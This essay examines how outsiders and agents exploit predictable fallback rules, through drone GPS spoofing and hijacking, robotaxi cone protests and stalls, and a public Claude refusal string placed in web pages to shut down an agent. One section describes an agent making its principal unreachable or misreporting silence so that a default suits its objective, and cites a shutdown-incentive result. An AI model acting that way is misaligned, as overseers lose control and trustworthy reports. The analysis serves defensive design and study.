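# How predictable fallback rules in autonomous agents can be exploited

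## Fallback rules and the two ways they can be exploited

A fallback rule determines what an autonomous agent does when it cannot rank its options and nobody with authority can decide for it in time. Suppose a software agent buys timber for a small furniture workshop. Supplier A, which the workshop already uses, charges $10,000 and delivers in 21 days. Supplier B charges $11,500 and delivers in 7. The agent cannot tell which offer is better, the order has to go out by six o'clock, and the owner is on a flight and does not answer. The fallback rule determines what the agent does at six, even if that is only to let the deadline pass.

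The owner is the agent's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts and whose decision it should seek. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. The rule consists of a trigger and a default action. The trigger is the condition that activates the rule, such as a lost link, an expired timer or a finding that the options are incomparable. The default action is what the agent then does. Anyone who wants the agent to take the default action has a reason to try to influence the trigger.

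Formal work on AI assistants often leaves out the case where the human doesn't answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the standard model, in which a robot can act at once, defer to a human or do nothing. If it defers, the human always responds, either letting it go ahead or switching it off. Real principals may be asleep or on a plane, and some decisions come too fast for them even when they are available. Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and create a serious safety hazard.

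### When options are incomparable

An agent may be unable to rank two offers because it lacks a fact that would decide between them, such as B's record on late deliveries. The offers may also be equally good, in which case the owner loses nothing if the agent tosses a coin. A less familiar possibility is that the offers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.

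The small-improvement test distinguishes incomparable options from equally good ones. Suppose the price of A drops by $50, making a better offer, A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, since whatever beats one of two equals beats the other. If the agent still cannot rank A+ above B, then A and B were not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career does not settle the choice. Preferences are incomplete if they leave some pairs of options incomparable.

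(Philosophers mostly say "incommensurable" here, and some keep "incomparable" for the narrower case where no comparison of any kind holds. Others deny that the phenomenon exists, and put it down to ignorance or to vagueness in the word "better". For a fallback rule the dispute matters less than one might expect, because the agent is stuck at six o'clock on all of these accounts.)

According to Wang, most AI agents could not reach such a finding because they are optimisers. They combine price and speed into one weighted score, which always produces a winner or a tie. Listing every option that no rival matches or beats on all counts would include too many, since B would make the list even if it were only one day faster and cost ten times as much. Wang tentatively suggests a remedy, still untested, in which the agent runs several scoring functions with different but equally defensible weights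 and prefers an option only when all of them agree.

Suppose the owner would accept any value between $80 and $150 for each day saved. At $80, B's 14-day lead is worth $1,120, which is less than the extra $1,500 it charges, so A wins by $380. At $150, the lead is worth $2,100 and B wins by $600. The scoring functions therefore rank the bids differently, and they would still do so if A cut its price by $50. If A cut its price by more than $600, it would win under all of them. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, builds the same structure from probabilities. The decision maker has a set of probability distributions and prefers gamble x to gamble y only if x has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

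Vetoes can produce incomparability too. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) describe a rule that ranks one option at least as high as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it trails by two points or more on any criterion. Suppose two options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The first does worse on two criteria and the second trails by two points on the third, so the rule ranks neither at least as high as the other.

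### The default actions

Designers have roughly six default actions to choose from, and in the timber case they lead to different orders:

- Stop and wait for the principal (a stop rule), so that the workshop orders nothing tonight.
- Keep the present arrangement unless an alternative is clearly better (a status quo rule), which means reordering from A.
- Follow the principal's last instruction, which means B if the owner's parting words were about speed.
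- Choose at random between the offers.
- Take the option with the best worst case, which is B: with delay priced at up to $150 a day, A could cost the workshop $13,150 and B only $12,550.
- Proceed on the agent's own judgement (a proceed rule), in which case the order depends on whatever the agent's objective favours.

Philosophers and economists have argued for several of these fallback rules. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts a coin toss between options that cannot be compared, but rejects it for "hard choices", where the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. In hard choices, Chang wants the machine to bring in a human. The small-improvement test does not distinguish these two cases, so an agent that relies on it alone cannot determine which advice applies. Wang is more accepting of coin tosses when little is at stake, as in a choice between Lisbon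 and Barcelona for a holiday.

Bewley defends the status quo rule, calling it inertia: a person stays with what they have unless they prefer an alternative. Bewley concedes that rationality does not require inertia and adds it as an extra assumption. One benefit is protection against a money pump. Someone who chooses haphazardly among incomparable options might give up A and a little money for B, then swap B for C and C for A, and end up with A again but less money. Under inertia, they would accept a swap only if it were a clear improvement, so the cycle would never start. A random default therefore has its own weakness, which an outsider can exploit by making repeated offers.

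The worst-case rule, which Bewley credits in this form to Gilboa and Schmeidler, values each option at its lowest expected value across the set of distributions. This always produces a ranking or a tie, so the agent can always compare its options. However, an outsider who knows the set can compute the agent's choice as easily as the owner can.

### Why designers want the rule to be predictable

A fallback rule is not much use to the people who depend on it unless they can predict what the agent will do. An engineer wants to cut the link in a test and see the agent do what the rule prescribes. An auditor wants to compare a log of last night's orders with a written rule, and the owner wants to know before boarding what will happen at six. According to Anthropic's constitution, clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate.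 But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and then lead to poor outcomes when the model follows them rigidly. Anthropic wrote when it announced the constitution that it uses such rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour, partly because they make a model's actions more testable. OpenAI gives a related reason for publishing its behaviour guidelines, the Model Spec, which is that they give people something concrete to examine and question.

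The claim that rules make manipulation harder seems right for persuasion but wrong for manipulation that works by triggering a rule. A firm rule protects against persuasion because the agent will not weigh arguments for breaking it. A flat prohibition, such as never helping with a biological weapon, also has no trigger for anyone to set off. A fallback rule, however, commits the agent to a certain action if a certain condition holds, so an outsider who can bring about the condition does not need to persuade the agent. Keeping the rule secret would help a little, but anyone who deals with the agent often enough can work out the rule by watching, and secrecy gives up much of the rule's value.

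### Manipulation by an outsider

Manipulation by an outsider occurs when a third party causes or fakes the trigger because it benefits from the default action. Whether this pays depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the attempt sets off a trigger that would otherwise have stayed quiet. Let D be what the default action is worth to the outsider, P what the principal's likely choice is worth to the outsider, and c the cost of the attempt, including the risk of getting caught. A risk-neutral outsider profits when

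p × (D − P) > c.

Suppose the timber order is worth $2,000 in profit to supplier A, and the owner, if reached, would pick A with a probability of 40%. Then P is $800. Under a status quo rule, the default action gives A the order, so D is $2,000 and A gains $1,200 from the default. If A has an even chance of setting off the trigger, the attempt is worth $600, or an expected $450 after its $150 cost. If the agent flips a fair coin instead, D falls to $1,000 and the attempt is worth only $100, so A does better not to interfere with the owner's inbox. If the agent chose at random with the owner's own odds, 40 to 60, neither supplier would gain from setting off the trigger, but the agent would have to know those odds.

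The condition also shows that the likely manipulator depends on the default. A stop rule gives A nothing tonight, but a third supplier that needs another week to prepare an offer might pay quite a lot for the delay. If thousands of workshops run the same agent with the same rule, an outsider needs to learn how the rule works only once and can spread that part of c over all of them.

### Manipulation by the agent

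The agent itself stands to gain from a fallback rule whenever its objective scores the default action higher than what the principal would have chosen. If the timber agent's developers trained it to keep spending down, reordering from A scores well, even though the owner would probably have paid for speed. Manipulation by the agent occurs when the agent causes, claims or fails to prevent the trigger because the default action suits its objective. For instance, it might send its question ten minutes after take-off when it could have sent it that morning. This doesn't require malice, only some influence over whether the question reaches the owner and an objective that rewards using that influence.

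A result about shutdown suggests that the problem will be common. Benavoli and colleagues report a proof by Thornley that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the button pressed. Thornley also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Losing touch with a principal is a milder event than shutdown, but the same reasoning seems to apply, because an agent that cares how the order turns out will usually care whether the owner or the rule decides it. The incentive would disappear if the agent were neutral, meaning that it would give up nothing to cause or prevent the trigger.

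### Accidents, causes and claims

Most triggers fire by accident, as when a phone runs out of battery or, sometimes, when two offers are incomparable. Manipulation differs from accident in why the trigger fired, and the test is whether it would still have fired under a different default action. A storm delays the owner's plane whichever supplier the rule favours, but a supplier that floods the owner's inbox because the rule favours it would not have done so under another rule. The agent sees the same silence at six o'clock in both cases, so a single incident is weak evidence. A long record is better evidence, because accidents should occur at about the same rate whoever gains, while manipulated triggers should be more common when someone gains more from the default. Even a long record is imperfect evidence, because the owner may happen to travel in the weeks when the big orders fall due.

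Exploits also differ in whether someone causes the trigger or falsely claims it has occurred. An outsider can make the owner unreachable or send the agent a false notice that the owner is away. An agent can ask too late to get an answer, or report that no answer came when one did. Checking a second channel to the owner exposes the false notice, and a message log exposes the false report. Checks help much less when someone has caused the trigger, because the logs will correctly show that the condition was met.

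Some cases fall between the two, because the agent's ranking may depend on how the options are described. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) describe an experiment by McNeil and colleagues on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18% of participants when the outcomes were presented as survival figures, and by 44% when the same outcomes were presented as deaths. This is only indirect evidence about AI agents, because the participants were people and the wording changed their preferences without leaving them unable to choose. Still, it is plausible that an outsider could disrupt an agent's ranking without changing the offers themselves.

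An agent's claim that it cannot rank two options is probably the hardest to check. No log records such an inability, and Wang argues that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incomparability from a tie or from uncertainty. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to count two options as incomparable only if the decision maker will pay a little to postpone the choice. This would at least make the claim costly, but an artificial agent would have to pay with something that counts toward its own objective, since an agent indifferent to its owner's money loses nothing by spending it.

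## Drones that lose their radio link

A drone that loses its radio link can't receive instructions from its pilot. Unlike a car, it can't stop and wait indefinitely, because its battery will run out. Manufacturers therefore build fallback rules into drones, and researchers have run flight tests to see how an outsider could exploit those rules.

A drone may follow a fallback rule when it loses its control link, which carries the pilot's commands, or satellite positioning, usually GPS. Many drones have a separate default for each failure. According to *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target With Multiple Agents* (2023), consumer drones usually fly home when they lose the remote controller's signal and land when they lose navigation or run low on battery. Some drones hover instead, and a few resume the mission once they regain positioning.

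### What each default depends on

To return home, a drone needs its current position and a correct record of where home is. *SoK* (Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019), a survey of drone security, cites a study in which GPS jamming stopped the return function from working. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) includes a test of this function in which the drone flies out, comes back and lands at whatever point its navigation identifies as home. Some drones can return home without GPS by using cameras or an estimate of their own movement.

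The home point can be wrong even when nobody has interfered. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, cite a poll of 774 owners of one popular drone. Nearly a third had seen it fly away, and for 122 of them it never came back. Afman and colleagues searched online forums and concluded that the return function was the most common cause. Impatient owners took off before the drone had saved its new home point, so it headed for an earlier one, sometimes several states away.

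A drone that hovers without knowing its position can hold only its height, and the wind carries it sideways. A downward-facing camera can correct for this drift, but someone can falsify the camera's input too, and Nassi and colleagues describe a study that hijacked a drone this way. A hovering drone also lands when its battery runs out. Afman and colleagues point out that a thief could cut a drone's link for this reason, wait for it to come down, and take the cargo.

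A drone that lands immediately needs safe ground beneath it, and the trigger for landing may be false. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier demonstration in which researchers forced a drone to land by making its position appear to be inside a no-fly zone. Continuing the mission is even harder because motion sensors alone are too inaccurate to guide the drone. Most consumer drones therefore will not fly on autopilot without satellite positioning.

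Afman and colleagues built a device that can end a flight without knowing the drone's position. It cuts the propellers short, leaving enough lift for a controlled descent but too little to keep flying. The operator cannot reverse this in the air, so a false trigger would force down a working drone. They also argue that the right default depends on what is below. A kill switch may suit empty fields, while a drone above a crowd may need wings to glide clear. Such a rule would need a reliable map of where people are.

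### Steering a drone through its fallback rule

Noh and colleagues wanted to protect sites such as airports from hostile drones. Jamming often makes an intruding drone hover or land, which leaves any explosives it carries at the site. To find a way to move the drone elsewhere, they first worked out what four consumer models do when GPS fails and when a signal returns.

| When GPS fails | When a signal returns | Model | Largest error in steering direction |
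|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | DJI Phantom 3 Standard | About 19° |
| Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | DJI Phantom 4 | Under 3° |
| Hovers without GPS | Resumes its planned route | Parrot Bebop 2 | 10° |
| Hovers without GPS | Waits for a new command from the pilot | 3DR Solo | Under 9°, in simulation only |
| Lands | Stays in fallback mode | No model found | Not tested |

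The first three models can be exploited because they leave the fallback automatically when they receive a satellite signal, even a counterfeit one. A DJI drone then tries to hold its position, so a false signal indicating that it has drifted makes it fly the other way to compensate. The Bebop resumes its mission, but sets its course from the false position. Noh and colleagues flew each of these three models ten times, and each time the drone went roughly where they wanted. The Phantom 4 was easier to steer accurately than the Phantom 3, apparently because its extra sensors made its flight more stable.

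The Solo, by contrast, ignores satellite signals once its fallback rule takes effect and until the pilot intervenes, so a false position has no effect on it during that time. Noh and colleagues could steer the simulated Solo only by keeping the fallback from starting. In the earlier formula, D is close to zero for an outsider who wants to move the drone, and such an outsider wants to avoid triggering the fallback. But D may be high for someone who only wants the delivery to fail, because the Solo stops its mission and waits for the pilot. If that person has also jammed the control link, the pilot's command will not arrive.

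A more sensitive trigger would help the Solo, but GPS errors are common between tall buildings, and entering fallback mode at every suspicious reading would keep interrupting ordinary flights. The Solo therefore tolerates brief disagreement between its GPS and its motion sensors, and the simulated attack stayed within that tolerance. Noh and colleagues expect the operators of hostile drones to accept some tolerance too, because they want to finish their missions. A delivery company would also have to choose between a more sensitive trigger and fewer interrupted flights.

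The method required knowing each model's fallback rule, and keeping the rule secret did little to protect it. The manuals of the two DJI drones and the Bebop explain what happens when the remote control signal fails, but not whether the drone has a fallback for GPS. Noh and colleagues found out by interrupting the GPS signal and watching the manufacturers' phone apps. Their plan assumes that a defender will have studied every model on the market, which takes one analysis per model, and will have equipment that recognises an intruder's model on sight.

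Ten flights per model is a small sample, and all four models date from the mid-2010s. The Bebop test also assumed that the outsider knew the drone's next destination, which in practice they would have to estimate. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues later wrote in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* that little was known about how drones respond to false GPS signals in real conditions, where they also use cameras and other navigation aids. They consider it difficult to take full control of a drone without crashing it. The tests therefore show that some fallback rules made steering possible, but not that every drone is easy to steer.

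### A drone with no fallback rule

The Crazyflie is a very small drone popular with researchers. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024), Mekdad, Acar and colleagues cut its radio link in two flight modes. The drone crashed in autonomous mode, where a computer program directed the flight, but in manual mode it stayed in the air and held the pilot's last command until it received a new one.

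The program reached the autonomous drone through an interface on the ground computer, so cutting the link probably cut the drone off from whatever was flying it, which would explain why it did worse. Mekdad and colleagues attribute the crash to the lack of a safe mode. The Crazyflie still did something by default when the link failed, but nobody seems to have chosen that behavior with an attacker in mind.

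Holding the last command kept the drone in the air, but it also made the drone easier to steal. Mekdad and colleagues connected their own controller to the waiting drone and took full control of it. They also found that a drone waiting for its first connection accepts anyone, because it does not authenticate the user. The safety of a stop rule therefore depends on how well the drone recognises its principal when contact resumes. The hijacking equipment cost $70 and the jamming equipment $410, so c was low in both cases, at least before counting the risk of getting caught.

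(The paper reports on one Crazyflie and does not say how often each test was repeated. Holding the last command would also be less benign if that command had been to fly forward.)

Mekdad and colleagues recommend a safe mode that lands the drone, sends it home or transmits its location. That would probably have prevented the crashes. But the Crazyflie would then need trustworthy position data to return home, as larger drones do, and landing may let a thief take it.

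### Returning along the outward route

Nassi and colleagues suggest a default that would not rely on GPS. The drone would store every manoeuvring command from take-off. If it detected an attack that had corrupted its GPS and cut off its pilot, it would perform the opposite of each command, in reverse order, until it was back where it started. They present this as a hypothesis and ask how accurate it would be.

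A simple calculation suggests that reversed commands would not be accurate enough on their own. Suppose a drone flies 1,000 metres out in 100 seconds and, guided by GPS, steers into a crosswind at 3 metres per second to stay on course. On the way back, the reversed commands steer it downwind at 3 metres per second and the wind adds another 3, so after 100 seconds it is 600 metres from home. A gust that blew only on the outward flight would also cause an error, because the recorded commands would include corrections for wind that is no longer there.

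Real drones can do better by measuring their own movement. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) reports on kilometre-scale flights without satellite positioning during a competition. When the system estimated its position only by adding up its measured movements, the typical error reached 53 metres. Comparing the terrain below with a height map kept the error under 11 metres. In a separate test, the researchers gave the system a starting position that was about 32 metres off, and it reduced the error to about 4 metres once trees came into view. A drone that is 53 metres off could land on a road or a roof, though an error of 11 metres might be tolerable in an open field.

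*There's No Place Like Home* (Warren, Greeff and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of retracing. The drone builds a visual map on the way out, then flies the route in reverse by matching its camera images to that map. Small errors matter less than they do when a drone reverses its commands, because each match corrects the drone's position relative to the path. The system tracked the drone's position at up to 55 km/h and at heights of 5 to 25 metres, and the drone flew autonomously along a complicated 450-metre path.

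These results are encouraging, but Warren and colleagues only simulated the GPS failure, by ordering the drone to start its return. They tested the default action but not its trigger, so the results don't show whether a drone would notice a careful forgery in time. The design also relies on a person to take over when the drone is hovering at the end of the route, or to fly it manually if its software doesn't respond in time. If an attacker had jammed the control link, that person couldn't take control.

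Older trials show that a drone able to reach a place cannot always find its way back. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes tests in May 2017 in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, flew drones through vegetation and a warehouse without GPS. Of 303 runs, 49 reached the goal and 23 got back to the start. The course was difficult and the technology is now nine years old, so these figures are a poor guide to present performance.

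Retracing the outward route would stop an outsider from steering the drone with fake satellite signals, which improves on the rules that Noh and colleagues exploited. But an outsider who only wants the drone to leave could still send it home by jamming its radio link. Anyone who watched the outward flight could also predict the return route, and an observer might be able to follow the drone back to its operator.

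A drone may also be able to get its position from other drones. Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad (2019), in *Drones in Distress*, point out that detecting a false signal does not tell a drone where it is. They propose that the drone work out its location from its neighbours' positions and its distance from them. They model this as a game in which the operator commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds, which fairly describes any fallback rule that outsiders can learn. In their simulations, the defence made capture less likely.

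But relying on neighbours also exposes a drone to attacks on those neighbours. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated swarms in which each drone adjusts its course to the reported positions of the others. Giving one drone a false position could make a different drone collide with an obstacle. Errors of up to about 10 metres were sometimes enough, and many defences ignore errors that small because ordinary GPS is no more accurate. The researchers' improved search tool found such weaknesses with an average success rate of 60.2% for one swarm algorithm and 86.5% for another. Eldosouky and colleagues' method may resist some of these attacks because it also tries to identify which drone is under attack, but neither paper tests this.

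### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011, Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, and state television showed an aircraft that looked largely intact. Iranian officials credited their electronic warfare forces. An Iranian engineer, speaking anonymously to the *Christian Science Monitor* that month, claimed that Iran had cut the drone's radio link, which put it on autopilot, and had then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran as if it were landing at its base in Afghanistan. US officials acknowledged losing a drone but attributed the loss to a malfunction.

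If the engineer was right, an outsider exploited a rule that made the drone return to base when it lost its link. The public evidence does not establish that Iran jammed the link or falsified the drone's position, or show what the aircraft's fallback rule was.

The consumer tests only weakly support the Iranian account. Noh and colleagues note that civilian GPS signals have neither encryption nor authentication, while the military signal is encrypted. Outsiders don't know whether the RQ-170 was relying on the military signal at the time. A drone can also lose its link by accident. Afman and colleagues mention a US Navy unmanned helicopter that flew on by itself for 30 minutes in 2010 after a software fault cut it off from its pilots. An intact airframe is some evidence against a violent crash, but a malfunctioning drone can also come down gently. The Iranian account is plausible, but the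 case doesn't prove that a military drone's fallback rule has been exploited.

### Armed drones and the pressure to proceed

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, covers semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms, meaning weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. If communications degrade or fail, such a weapon must not select and engage new targets by itself. More generally, under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended should end the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

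This is a stop rule for new targets, but it leaves room to proceed against a target that the operator selected before the link failed. The directive also does not ban weapons that select their own targets, although it requires most of them to pass a senior review before development and again before fielding.

A defender has an obvious reason to exploit a rule that makes an attack drone stop when it loses its radio link. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time with a working link. If jamming makes the drone break off, the success rate falls to zero. If the drone instead continues on its own and succeeds 50% of the time, jamming lowers the rate by only ten percentage points and may no longer be worthwhile. A rule to proceed therefore protects the attacker's mission against jamming in a way that even a better-written stop rule cannot.

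In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam drone links heavily, and a pilot often loses the signal on the final approach, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Some drones therefore stay connected to the pilot through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but the cable adds weight and can snag. Others use software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and guides the drone for the last stretch without a link.

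That software complies with the directive's rule on lost communications, provided that a person selected the target. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or the target turns out to be the wrong vehicle. A decoy or smoke could also interfere with the software's tracking of the target.

The conflict with the directive's default is sharper when the link fails before the pilot has chosen a target. The drone then has to give up the attack, which is what an enemy jamming the link wants, and a military that keeps losing drones this way has a strong reason to let them choose targets themselves. But if they did so whenever they lost the link, anything that cut it, including a software fault or careless jamming by their own side, would also take the human out of the decision.

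## Robotaxis and language-model agents that stop when in doubt

Designers often give robotaxis and language-model agents a rule to stop when in doubt, because a robotaxi can stop and wait for help far longer than a drone can hover, and a language-model agent can end a conversation. The rule limits what an outsider can make the agent do, but it also lets an outsider disable the agent by triggering the rule. People have done this to robotaxis and to agents built on Anthropic's Claude models.

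### How a robotaxi stops

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help cars in unclear situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants give advice when a car requests it, but they neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. The car's software can accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

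A car that stops because it is uncertain waits for a remote assistant's answer. A car may also stop because it has lost contact with the assistants. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that a car that loses contact often enters a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over to the side of the road. The office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without help. If it can't, it may stop in a traffic lane.

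An answer from an assistant doesn't guarantee safety either. The office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had passed a school bus displaying its stop sign, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

### Traffic cones on bonnets

In July 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. KQED (2023) describes a car that began flashing its side lights and then sat still. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that such cars stayed stuck until a technician reset them. A reporter from Mission Local (2023) watched the group stop a Waymo car and a Cruise car in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. In the group's experience, company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

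The protesters stopped the cars deliberately to get attention before a state regulator voted on letting both companies expand their services in the city. In the earlier formula, D was publicity and P was close to zero, because a car that keeps driving attracts no news coverage. c was tiny because cones were easy to find, although the group stayed anonymous because it was unclear whether the protest was legal. The regulator still approved Waymo's commercial service that August.

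Fortune (2023) quotes the group's complaint that robotaxis block buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic. A car stopped by a cone can also block them, but it can't run a red light or hit anyone while it stands still. One empty car on a quiet street does little harm if a crew is ten minutes away. Later that month, the group joked online that Cruise had trapped drivers by stalling two of its own cars at opposite ends of a block. The stalls were apparently accidental, but they show that two stopped cars can be enough to close a street.

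### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog left some cars waiting on streets already congested.

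Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the regulator that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo adds that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it doesn't show how many stops the dark signals caused.

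(Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The filing shows that this was the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.)

The stop rule had worked while few cars needed help at once. Suppose 500 cars share 50 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants can give 100 answers a minute, so each car can get at most one every five minutes. If a car normally drives for ten minutes between questions, the fleet sends fewer than 50 requests a minute and the assistants keep up. If dark signals make each car ask after two minutes of driving, it stands still for three minutes of every five. These numbers are invented, because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

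In this situation, the cars' own requests make the principal's staff unavailable. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others. A car could therefore receive an answer to its request and still be unable to move.

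*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for the city. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, others got in the way of fire crews, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported robotaxi incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It had kept these records for other purposes and could not fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

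Nobody is known to have caused the power cut to stop the cars, but the outage shows what a deliberate attempt could achieve. An outsider could keep the assistants busy by making enough cars uncertain at once, without touching the cars or cutting their links. Because the assistants serve the whole fleet, a surge in one city might slow answers in another. Blacking out a third of a city would take considerable resources, so c would be high for that method.

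Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people it had added. Since July 2026, a California law has also required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

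These changes should make a repeat of the December stoppage less likely. The alert would also catch a deliberate surge if it involved dead signals, but another cause of widespread uncertainty could produce the same queue. The blackout mark moves the cars partway towards a proceed rule, because they ask for confirmation less often but still take turns at a dark junction. An outsider could in principle try to fake the mark, though it is hard to see who would gain much from reducing these requests.

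### Stoppages in 2026

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. KQED mentions the incident but doesn't explain why the car was in the way, so it may not have involved a fallback rule.

Later that month, on the evening of 31 March, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cited local media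 reports that some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

A Chinese commentary published in July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk rule that stopped the cars where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. The commentary cites no source for this explanation, so the cause remains uncertain.

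There is no public evidence that anyone attacked the Wuhan cars. But if the commentary is right, an attacker who interrupted Baidu's servers could stop a hundred cars at once without controlling any of them. The rule's name would also be misleading, because stopping in the middle lane of a ring road is unlikely to be the option with the least risk.

According to the same commentary, a draft mandatory Chinese standard completed in June would require cars to handle lost contact or failed remote assistance using their own systems. This would help only if those systems could find somewhere safe to stop. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months after the incident and had restored it by late July.

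### A string of text that stopped Claude

An outsider can stop a language-model agent with text alone. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations for content that violates its policies. When a classifier intervenes, Claude stops, sometimes partway through an answer, and the software running it receives a refusal code. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* included a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that triggered a refusal without any harmful content, so that developers could test how their software handled one.

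Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that the string could also work when an outsider placed it in documents, support tickets, logs or shared chats that Claude would later read. The trigger was public and reliable, which made it useful for both testing and denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable.

Some website owners used the string to keep Claude out. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of their blog after receiving a lot of spam written by language models. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the app paused the chat. The string didn't always work, partly because Claude often read a stored copy of a page from before the change. One reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude away from code repositories, and Aphyr thought it would. Another complained that publicising the method would lead someone to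 block it, and Aphyr replied that Anthropic had already published the string.

Site owners have a reasonable interest in deciding which agents use their pages. The outage was their only aim, and causing it took almost no effort. But the string also stopped Claude when a user had asked it to read the page for a harmless purpose, and that user might not have known why.

### Why the refusals continued

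A single encounter with the string could disable Claude for the rest of a conversation. Chat software usually sends the model the earlier conversation with each new message, so once the string was in that history, every later request contained it and Claude refused again. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused part of the conversation before continuing.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes how a refusal string affected Tom, an AI agent built on Claude. Someone left the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where editors exchange messages, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch". Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched the page, the session stopped without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, which made it look as though the agent had done something wrong. The operators first removed the agent's Wikipedia task, but the failures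 continued, probably because the string was already in the saved history.

Finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging. One of the operators then cleared the history and changed the software to replace the string before Claude could read it. Tom wrote this account itself, so it is not independent evidence, but if the comment it quotes is real, the stoppage was clearly deliberate.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. A version of Anthropic's developer page *Streaming refusals* from that month no longer includes it, which fits his report. But disabling the string doesn't remove the underlying stop rule. Olejnik notes in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that other text about sensitive subjects may also cause refusals, though less predictably. The chance p that an attempt succeeds has therefore probably fallen, but not to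 zero.

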